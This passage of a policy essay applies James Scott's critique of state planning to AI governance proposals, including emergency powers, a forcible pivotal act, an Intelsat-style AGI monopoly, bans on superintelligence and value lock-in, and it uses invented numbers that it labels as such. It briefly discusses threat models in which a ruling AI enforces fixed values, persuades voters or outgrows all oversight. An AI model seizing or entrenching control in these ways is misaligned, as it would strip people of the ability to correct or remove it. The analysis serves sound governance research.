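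**Who gains from the claim?** Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's report appeared as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI is helping to improve itself. But Anthropic also had reasons to play down the danger, and METR found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Companies that oppose regulation gain from denying an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells repeat Wæver's warning that states may exploit one to expand their own power. An interest like this is a reason to have somebody else check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

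Before a government takes any new powers, it should say what evidence would end the emergency. METR's own list of doubts suggests some tests. The case for urgency would weaken if Anthropic's rate of progress fell back towards its earlier level, or if better benchmark scores did not lead to better results on messy work that nobody can grade automatically. It would strengthen if AI began to carry out the most important parts of training on its own. Without such tests, planners can treat a near-catastrophe as evidence that they need more power, and the absence of one as evidence that the plan is working. An expiry date would force a review, but the reviewers would still need these tests.

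**What is lost by waiting?** Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real, and that *p* is 40% if it is and zero if it isn't. Adopting the table's sound plan now would give an expected net gain of 5. If a year of research would show whether the danger is real, a government could wait and adopt the plan only if it is. The expected gain would then be 7.5, minus the expected loss from being unprotected for that year. If a share *s* of the danger falls in that year, the expected loss is about 10*s*, so waiting is better when *s* is below a quarter. These figures are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the plan would work as well a year later.

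METR's estimate matters most for this last check. Faster progress puts more of the danger in the coming year. It may also make a later plan less effective, because small, hard-to-find clusters would start to matter sooner. But a government can prepare while it waits, by registering chips, as Barnett recommends, and giving outside auditors access to the leading companies. It can then act sooner once the evidence is clearer, without having given anyone a monopoly.

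## Checking whether a narrow or temporary mandate changes the result

Even people who distrust emergency powers may accept a plan that does one thing and then stops. Its defenders can point out that Tanzania's planners wanted to permanently change how millions of people lived, whereas an AI plan might only block one kind of machine, or last only until the danger has passed. Such limits address part of Scott's criticism, but how much depends on what the plan limits.

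### Four measures of narrowness

A plan's scope is what its leaders may use their power for, and its duration is how long they may hold that power. Its reach is the number of people, places and machines its leaders must inspect or coerce. Its reversibility is how easily people could later undo its effects.

A plan can be narrow by one measure and very broad by another. Tanzanian officials could burn a family's old house in an afternoon, but the family could never go back. A ban on large training runs has a narrow purpose, but its inspectors may eventually have to search for small clusters worldwide.

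Scott allowed that fixed routines can work very well for an institution whose purpose is narrow, simple and unchanging. But he also thought that rigid single-purpose institutions are fragile when conditions change. He noted that family farms, which can switch crops and spread their risks, had outlasted many huge specialised farms.

Preventing dangerous AI is a narrow purpose, but it is complicated and changes over time. As training gets cheaper, a fixed limit on the size of training runs soon becomes nearly useless. Letting the enforcers lower the limit whenever they see fit keeps the rule working but gives them a growing discretionary power, so planners can't keep the mandate both narrow and effective.

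### Three plans that claim to be limited

| Measure | Forcible pivotal act | Intelsat for AGI | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Narrow: stop others from building dangerous AI | Broad: build superintelligence and decide its uses | Narrow for the pause, very broad for the treaties |
| Duration | Days, if one act is enough | Until five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest | One month, with possible extensions |
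| Reach | Dangerous projects everywhere | Training runs above a limit that may fall | Frontier developers in countries that take part |
| Reversibility | Very low | Fairly high at first, lower as the project's lead grows | High for the pause, uncertain for the treaties |

The pivotal act looks best on scope and duration, the measures its defenders usually mention. But the team would have overpowered every rival, and nobody else could restore the old balance of power. The act's brevity is even a disadvantage, because outsiders would have no time to object.

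Intelsat for AGI is limited mainly in time. Forethought's draft treaty is written as an interim arrangement and calls for definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Members would have until 2035 if AGI arrived in 2030, but only two years if it arrived in 2043. The deadline could depend on the judgement of an expert committee, which would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived.

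The draft does not say what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old rules continue, whoever benefits from them has a reason to stall. If everything lapses, including the ban on outside training runs, members might renew a bad arrangement to avoid a sudden race. A fallback rule would help. For example, the ban could continue while the founders had equal votes until they agreed on something else. That would give the United States a strong reason to negotiate.

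The clause is also fairly easy to remove. Amending the treaty takes two thirds of the votes, which the United States could reach alone under some readings of the voting rules. Avoiding lock-in comes last in MacAskill's list of aims, which he orders roughly by importance.

His third, much more modest idea is a convention that would begin when AI crossed a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. According to Forethought's summary, the United States would then pause frontier development for a month and bring countries together to draft treaties. Experts would decide when the threshold had been crossed, guided by technical tests, investment and economic data. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights.

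MacAskill thinks a month is short enough for a leading country to accept, since he expects its lead to be longer than that. Delegates would also know more than today's politicians and could use better AI to help them think. If they needed more time, they could extend the pause. The plan is close to Scott's advice to take small steps, because the planners commit to a pause without deciding what will follow it.

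MacAskill lists ten groups of issues for the treaties to cover, including new weapons, the ownership of resources in space, the rights of digital minds and the survival of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. If delegates took these in turn, they would have three days for each group. He replies that they would do most of the drafting beforehand, as drafters of national constitutions often do. That would help only if the people who will live under the treaties also have time to read and contest the drafts.

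The threshold could also cause problems. If the experts declared it too early, the world might pause for an intelligence explosion that didn't happen, and be less willing to pause again. If progress went from the threshold to superintelligence in weeks, the delegates would arrive too late. MacAskill's best guess is that the explosion will build up over months or a few years, and the plan suits that case much better than the other two.

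### How Intelsat's interim agreement ended

The original Intelsat is the best precedent for a temporary arrangement that its most powerful member gave up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says that the United States wanted a global satellite system quickly, partly to score a victory in the space race. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. Two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

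| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, in force from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible through an agreed procedure |

Even under the interim agreements, the United States could not decide everything alone. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed support from partners holding another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

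The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The interim agreements required talks on definitive ones, which began in February of that year. Delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The temporary arrangement lasted eight and a half years, including four years after talks began. If an agreement on AGI also took four years from the start of talks to take effect, members would have to start talks within a year of AGI's arrival to meet the five-year deadline.

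American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible, and they expected to accept a smaller role later in exchange for early control. Europeans agreed because everyone thought the American lead in satellites would shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the later negotiations. The promise to renegotiate also made agreement faster, since the parties could postpone their hardest disputes.

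The United States also needed other countries to assign radio frequencies and to build or permit ground stations, because a satellite system that no other country would connect to was of little use. Forethought notes that the United States depends on its allies even more for AI today, because they help make the chips, but it might depend on them less once it owned enough chips.

Whether the precedent applies depends on how power shifts during the interim period. Suppose AGI made the American economy double every year while its partners' economies grew by 3% a year. By the deadline five years later, the American economy would be 32 times its original size and its partners' about 1.16 times theirs, so it would have grown about 28-fold relative to them. Profit-sharing would narrow the gap, but a renegotiation in 2035 could favour the United States, whereas the one in 1969 favoured its partners.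 Forethought recognises that growing American dominance could make the United States less willing to accept an Intelsat-style bargain at all.

Intelsat's later history fits Scott's remark about the fragility of single-purpose bodies. Regional satellites competed with it in the 1980s, fibre-optic cables took over its direct telephone links in the 1990s, and it became a private company in 2001. This fragility protected its customers, who could switch to something better. An AI monopoly allowed to forbid rival systems could prevent such competition, so its customers would depend much more on the written deadline.

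### Temporary powers that lasted

American emergency powers have a less encouraging record. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. In November 2026 President Trump extended it for another year, past its 47th anniversary. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies the extension on the grounds that relations are still not normal and the two countries are still carrying out their January 1981 agreements.

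In September 2026 Trump also renewed a national emergency dating from the attacks of 11 September 2001, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). The United States had 51 active emergencies on 5 November, according to a Brennan Center count quoted in *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (EconoTimes 2026).

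These examples could mislead in the same way as Scott's choice of failed schemes, because people rarely write about emergencies that ended. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists every emergency declared under the act, which allows a fairer count. Presidents had declared 34 by the end of 2001. Ten of these were still in force in June 2026 through annual renewals, and most of the others had ended, including those over South Africa, Nicaragua and Panama.

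A 95% chance of renewal each year would be enough to produce this record. The share of emergencies surviving 24 renewals would be 0.95^24, or about 29%, which is close to ten out of 34. With a 95% chance of renewal, the average emergency would last 20 years, even though each renewal may seem reasonable to the president who signs it.

In some of these cases, another legal power replaced the one that ended. Presidents declared six emergencies between 1983 and 2001 to continue export controls, because Congress repeatedly let the law behind those controls expire. The law's expiry dates therefore led presidents to rely on another law with weaker limits. A separate emergency, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and then continued.

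Emergencies are hard to end partly because Congress lost its main way to end them. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let both houses cancel an emergency without the president's signature. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, explains that the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of cancellation in 1983, so Congress now needs two thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to keep. Courts often decline to judge whether an emergency exists. In January 2026 Trump extended his national energy emergency without further explanation, although his administration was blocking wind power.

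A long emergency is not always harmful. Many of these declarations are narrow, because they only freeze the property of particular foreigners, and reversible, because a president could lift them in a day. An AI monopoly would hold much more power, so routinely renewing its mandate would matter more.

Other temporary powers did end. A 1970 law let the president control wages and prices for about three years, then expired automatically in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). President Wilson declared a shipping emergency in 1917, and Congress ended it in 1921 along with other wartime measures. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, three years after it began.

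The wage and price law and the Iran emergency both had an end date. The president could renew the emergency himself, but he needed Congress to pass a law to keep the price controls. The best reform proposals would require Congress to approve extending emergencies too. EconoTimes reports that the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want declarations to lapse within 10 to 14 days unless Congress passes a new law, and that the Brennan Center proposes 30 days. For an AI project, legislatures and partner countries, not the project's board, would have to vote for each extension. MacAskill similarly supports requiring any major new institution to obtain fresh authorisation after a set period.

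### A task that never finishes

The first objection to a one-off act is that the act cannot finish the job. Factories could replace the chips, and even if they didn't, better methods would gradually make up for the loss. Suppose an act left only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power, and the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor *k* each year. The surviving chips could do what the whole stock had done before after:

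*t* = log 1,000 / log *k*

That is three years if *k* is 10, about six if *k* is 3, and ten if *k* is 2. Progress might slow after such an act because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but new factories would shorten the delay. The team would therefore have to act again or keep a permanent guard, and the plan would no longer be brief, which is what made it seem unlike a scheme to rule the world.

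Some narrow campaigns do finish. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared the disease eradicated in 1980, after which countries could stop routine vaccination, though governments still guard the remaining laboratory samples. The campaign came close to meeting the conditions in Scott's first remark, because the virus infected only people, the vaccine worked, and health workers could see who had the disease. A campaign against dangerous AI would have no such natural end, because people could reinvent a dangerous system after the last one was gone.

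A defender can answer that the team needs only enough time for a lasting solution, such as a proven way to align AI or a good defence against misaligned systems. This argument supports a temporary guard much better than a single act, and it gives a test for ending the guard, provided somebody outside the guard decides when the solution is good enough. If the guards decide, any remaining doubt gives them a reason to stay, much as the incomplete implementation of the 1981 agreements with Iran still helps to justify the US national emergency over Iran.

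### Who enforces the expiry date

The second objection is that a project with overwhelming power can ignore its expiry date. Its leaders have a selfish reason to step down only if others can make staying worse for them than leaving. Other countries had that power over Intelsat because the system needed their cooperation, but outsiders probably would not have it over an AI project with a decisive strategic advantage.

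Forethought wants the first AGI project's governance to be explicitly interim, partly because the project could become a de facto world government. A deadline would be most valuable in that situation, but also hardest to enforce. The same problem affects the convention, since the United States might sign treaties during the pause and then outgrow everyone who could hold it to them. MacAskill answers that the United States might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could require further development to take place through an international project.

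A deadline could still have some effect on a very strong project, because everyone can see that a date has passed, whereas people can argue for years about whether a leader has abused a vague power. Officers and engineers who would hesitate to disobey alone might refuse together once the mandate had clearly ended. Their refusal would matter only while the project still needed them. If AI had replaced most of them, its developers could train it to refuse the project's orders after the deadline, but the leaders would have years to undo that training.

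The more reliable answer is to hold the review while others still have power. MacAskill wants the threshold for his convention early enough that threats to steal weights or withhold chip-making equipment would still be effective. The same reasoning suggests that an AI monopoly should face its first renewal before AGI, not five years after it. The monopoly's treaty could also reduce the leading country's votes on fixed dates, starting while that country's partners can still shut down the data centres. At an early review, members would know less about the technology and might have to stop at an awkward moment, but if they wait until they fully understand it, they may no longer have the power to change the arrangement.

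### Effects on the four scores

| Measure | Scores it can lower | What would cancel the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Bypassed knowledge, because leaders leave most work to those who know it | The task requires control of a general-purpose technology |
| Short duration | Who can stop it, if outsiders decide on renewal; certainty, if they judge the results | Leaders renew their own mandate or become too strong to remove |
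| Limited reach | Legibility and bypassed consent | Cheaper training brings more people under the rules |
| Reversible effects | Certainty and who can stop it, because people can still correct mistakes | The plan removes the people or institutions that could reverse it |

A narrow or temporary mandate changes the result very little for the forcible pivotal act. Its narrow aim spares farms and hospitals from direct management, but it still scores badly on consent and on who can stop it.

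The clause as drafted does not change the earlier scores for Intelsat for AGI. Its score for who can stop it could stay middling for longer if the clause included an early review, a vote by outsiders and a fallback that favours the weaker members. The clause would still not address bypassed consent in the meantime, and five years after AGI may be too late for countries that had no say in building it.

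The convention's pause scores low on legibility and certainty, because inspectors would mostly need to watch a few large developers and delegates could change course after a month. It scores in the middle on the other two questions, because participants could leave but the United States would probably have the final say, and most of the world's people could not be consulted in so short a time. If the delegates used the month to found a permanent monopoly, it would have to be scored separately, and its scores should not be lower because the meeting was short.

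## Checking a permanent settlement against Scott's four rules

Some people want AI plans to be permanent, with no expiry date to force a new decision. Near the end of *Seeing Like a State*, Scott gave planners four rules of thumb that count against such plans. He advised them to take small steps, observing the results of each before planning the next. They should favour reversibility by choosing changes they can easily undo. They should also plan on surprises, for example by preparing farmland to grow any of several crops, and on human inventiveness, by assuming that people who join a project later will learn enough to improve its design.

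All four rules assume that planners don't know what is coming. Scott cited a nutrition leaflet from Yale's health clinic as a rare example of advice that allows for this. Scientists had discovered many essential nutrients in the previous two decades and would presumably find more, so the clinic recommended as varied a diet as possible. A permanent settlement for AI is more like a fixed diet based on the nutrients known so far.

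Scott also asked of any planned institution how much it increases the skills, knowledge and responsibility of the people in it. He admired the common law because judges keep adapting its broad principles to new cases. The table turns his rules and this question into questions about three arrangements that people might try to make permanent.

| Scott's advice | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Standing monopoly | Fixed values in a ruling AI |
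|---|---|---|---|
| Take small steps | Can governments begin with narrow limits and watch the effects? | Does each new power wait for evidence about the last? | Can anyone try the values on a small scale first? |
| Favour reversibility | Could people lift the ban if it proved to be a mistake? | Could members dissolve the project and build AI themselves? | Could people change the values once the AI is in charge? |
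| Plan on surprises | Would the ban still make sense if AI came to work very differently? | Would the voting rules survive huge economic changes? | Would the values give good answers in situations nobody has imagined? |
| Plan on human inventiveness | May researchers look for safer methods? | May outsiders improve the project's methods and rules? | May later generations improve on the founders' morality? |
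| Increase skills and responsibility | Do people learn to judge AI, or only to avoid it? | Do members make decisions, or only receive benefits? | Do people still govern anything important? |

### How a settlement could last

Lock-in is a state of affairs that later people can change only with great difficulty, or not at all. Most past settlements ended because their founders died, their successors wanted something else, or a foreign power defeated them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill explains how AI could remove these causes of change. A dominant government would train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, give the AI authority over robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places. As working versions learned from experience, officials would reload the original to check that the newer ones had not drifted. MacAskill compares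 this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. Such a system would be almost the opposite of the common law, because no judge could adapt an old principle, even if every living person wanted a change.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", which a government reaches if it can use ten secure years to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty more, and so on. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If, to use invented figures, the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would be about as secure in its first decade, but would have almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years. In the early years, people might not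 be able to tell which kind of government they had. A standing monopoly could become permanent in the same way, even if none of its founders wanted that.

### A ban that nobody lifts

Most prominent calls for a ban on superintelligence do not ask for a permanent one. A public statement from October 2025, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban "not lifted before" there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement with no end date, but suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as alignment researchers having a record of success over several years.

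Somebody still has to decide that such conditions have been met, and may keep putting it off. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a brief pause could become a "de facto permaban". People often postpone something frightening when the moment arrives, and each new group of leaders might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. Competitors would normally end the delay by going ahead themselves, but a worldwide ban or a monopoly removes them.

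People could also manipulate the conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points out that companies would try to satisfy the wording whether or not their systems were safe. If an absence of accidents would end the ban, supporters of the ban might cause accidents to keep it in place.

A short pause helped to end Germany's nuclear power industry. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down the country's seven oldest reactors for three months. They never restarted, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. This was not lock-in, because parliament could have reversed course during those twelve years.

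A permanent ban would be very costly if superintelligence could eventually be safe. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone. If *x* is the chance that it does, building it now increases life expectancy when:

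(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. But governments can also delay, so Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. By his formula, if the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years when the risk starts at 50% and about eight months when it starts at 20%.

These models count only people alive today, and the 1,400-year figure is a large assumption. Counting future generations could justify a much longer delay. It could also make a permanent ban look worse, because those generations would never get the benefits.

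### When the rules conflict

The rule about reversibility seems to favour a ban, but only while people can still lift it. Governments could lift a ban next year, but nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped human control, so a ban can be the cautious choice even though it is drastic. A permanent ban breaks the same rule, and the inspectors and police who enforce it could use their powers to prevent its repeal.

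Taking small steps can conflict with reversibility too. Companies usually improve their models gradually, which looks like Scott's advice, but one of the steps may irreversibly cross a threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI becomes uncontrollable somewhere in the next 100 units of progress, with every point equally likely. A developer who advances 60 units has a 60% chance of crossing the threshold, whether in three steps or in sixty. Small steps help only if they reveal the danger in time. If tests always detect the danger once a developer is within five units of the threshold, a developer who moves one unit at a time will always stop safely. One who moves twenty units at a time will miss the warning in three cases out of four, which leaves a 45% chance of crossing the threshold within the same 60 units.

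Scott's rule of taking small steps depends on standing back to observe after each one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models what happens when a developer pauses but learns nothing. If its computing power stays the same, the pause only adds time in which the existing model can cause harm. If computing power keeps growing, the developer later moves through the more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. In the paper's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the measure of accumulated risk and later avoids 0.201. A pause that begins after about month 13 adds more risk than it avoids. These results depend on the assumption that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous.

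Bostrom advises nearly the opposite: moving quickly towards AGI and pausing just before deploying it. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from a late pause because they could study the actual system. Whether to pause early or late therefore depends on how much researchers would learn and whether the system is safe enough to study.

Society could also cross a threshold without any single dangerous model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. If AI replaced both, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Each replacement might be easy to reverse, but the people who would want to reverse it would slowly lose their influence. Barnett adds that people who depend on AI may oppose restrictions on it. He suggests letting them keep using existing systems,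 which would make a ban easier to accept.

Beliefs may become harder to change as well. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden and lasting drops in diversity after new GPT versions came out, which is what this feedback would produce. The drops could have other causes and are far from permanent lock-in, but they are a reason not to assume that every option will remain available if we muddle through.

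Preventing lock-in may itself require a powerful authority. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson objects that MacAskill wants a central power able to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Such a power would be well placed to lock in its own values. Hanson also doubts that anyone could rule forever, because he expects Earth's civilization to meet alien competitors in about a billion years. That would not help anyone living under a bad settlement before then.

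A ban on research conflicts with the rule about inventiveness. Officials would need experts to tell them when superintelligence had become safe, but fewer people would have experience with advanced AI. Scott attended a 1991 meeting where Soviet farm specialists despaired over how much skill and initiative collective farmers had lost in three generations. One participant disagreed, but the worry applies even more to a ruling AI. People might keep a legal right to change its values but gradually lose the experience in governing they would need to use that right well.

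### What a review clause is worth

A review clause requires people to reconsider a settlement at set times. Let *q* be the chance that the settlement is right, and *D* the damage if it is wrong. A review would recover a share *r* of that damage, but it costs *k*, because people may delay investments or fight over the outcome. The clause is worth having when:

(1 − *q*) × *r* × *D* > *k*

All the figures in the table are invented.

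| Case | *q* | *r* | *D* | *k* | Expected benefit | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly confident founders, effective review | 80% | 50% | 100 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Almost certain founders | 98% | 50% | 100 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Review comes after the rulers are too strong to remove | 80% | 5% | 100 | 4 | 1 | No |
| Review might end a good settlement | 80% | 50% | 100 | 12 | 10 | No |

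With the first row's values for *r*, *D* and *k*, the founders should reject the clause only if *q* is above 92%. Scott's account is a reason to distrust founders who report such a high number, because he thought the planners he studied believed themselves far smarter and more farsighted than they were. If founders who feel 98% sure are right only 80% of the time, they should use 80% in the formula.

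The last row contains the best argument against a review clause. Suppose that a good ban prevents a loss of 1,000, and that a review has a 1% chance of wrongly ending it. With *q* at 80%, this adds 0.8 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 8 to the clause's expected loss, raising it from 4 to 12. The clause is then not worth having, even though the founders are no more certain than before. They could make it worthwhile again by requiring more votes to end the ban than to keep it.

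### Amendments, stages and exits

The draft treaty for a halt has a review conference every three years, but attending it gives most countries little power. Amendments need a unanimous vote of the executive council, so either the United States or China could block a change that every other country wanted. The drafters chose this rule partly to stop governments from weakening the treaty under short-term pressure. Requiring a large majority of members instead could resist that pressure almost as well without giving two countries a permanent veto.

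Forethought's work on voting shows how hard it is to plan on surprises. Forethought recommends fixing each country's votes in an AGI project at the start, because a country might otherwise gain power by creating millions of digital citizens or having robots raise huge numbers of children. But Forethought acknowledges that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed. Members could limit both dangers by recalculating the votes every ten years and capping how much any country could gain.

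A right of exit can also offer less freedom than it seems to. Under the draft treaty, a country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and the equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence, so leaving the treaty organisation would not free it from the ban. Such a limit is reasonable if one superintelligence could kill everyone, but it makes exit a poor safeguard against a bad ban.

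*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* proposes a much looser design. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider building a data centre large enough to overtake it. The fastest such data centre took about four months to build, so members would have some time to respond. If no outsider could build frontier AI, the paper would not include a right to withdraw.

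Founders can also grant powers in stages. A monopoly might begin by inspecting other people's data centres, and members would vote on the results before letting it train larger models. The proposal for a halt includes a similar build-up, starting with openness and measures to build trust. As with an early review, stages work only if members vote beforehand on whether the project may build any AI that could overpower them.

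The founders of a ruling AI could require it to accept amendments passed by a lawful vote, but this would be weak protection if the AI could persuade almost anyone. MacAskill also expects that rulers may one day be able to choose the preferences of new AI beings, and perhaps of children. A government could then hold honest elections among citizens it had designed to agree with it.

### The case for permanence

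Scott would have waived his reversibility rule if catastrophe seemed imminent, but some arguments for permanence do not depend on an emergency. A reversible commitment may deter nobody. If developers expect a ban to lapse, they can spend its last years preparing to race. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that AI could let a country make an irrevocable promise to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would hurt the country too. An enemy who believed the promise would have a strong reason not to attack.

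However, a machine that nobody can call off would also retaliate after a false alarm. Deterrence also does not require a permanent rule. For example, a company that needs to earn its money back within ten years has no reason to prepare for the end of a ban that is secure for thirty years.

Another argument for permanence is that some mistakes allow no second try. If each review has a 1% chance of wrongly ending a ban, holding one every three years for 90 years gives a 26% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.99^30). Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody could reasonably want fewer reviews. But a treaty with no lawful way out can also fail. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom, and a secret project would be more dangerous than an open debate about changing the rules.

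MacAskill points out that fascists and people who care about freedom could use the same argument to entrench their values. Each group might think it reckless to leave open the possibility that the other will take over one day. The argument would convince whoever is in power, so it cannot show which values deserve to be permanent.

Entrenchment works better for rules that let people correct mistakes. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because its drafters had seen the Nazis destroy a democracy partly by legal means. The founders of an AI monopoly could similarly entrench free elections, the right to criticise the project and outsiders' power to amend its rules, and leave everything else open. Later generations could then decide whether to keep the founders' other values. The German constitution leaves even more open, because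 its last article lets the German people replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt.
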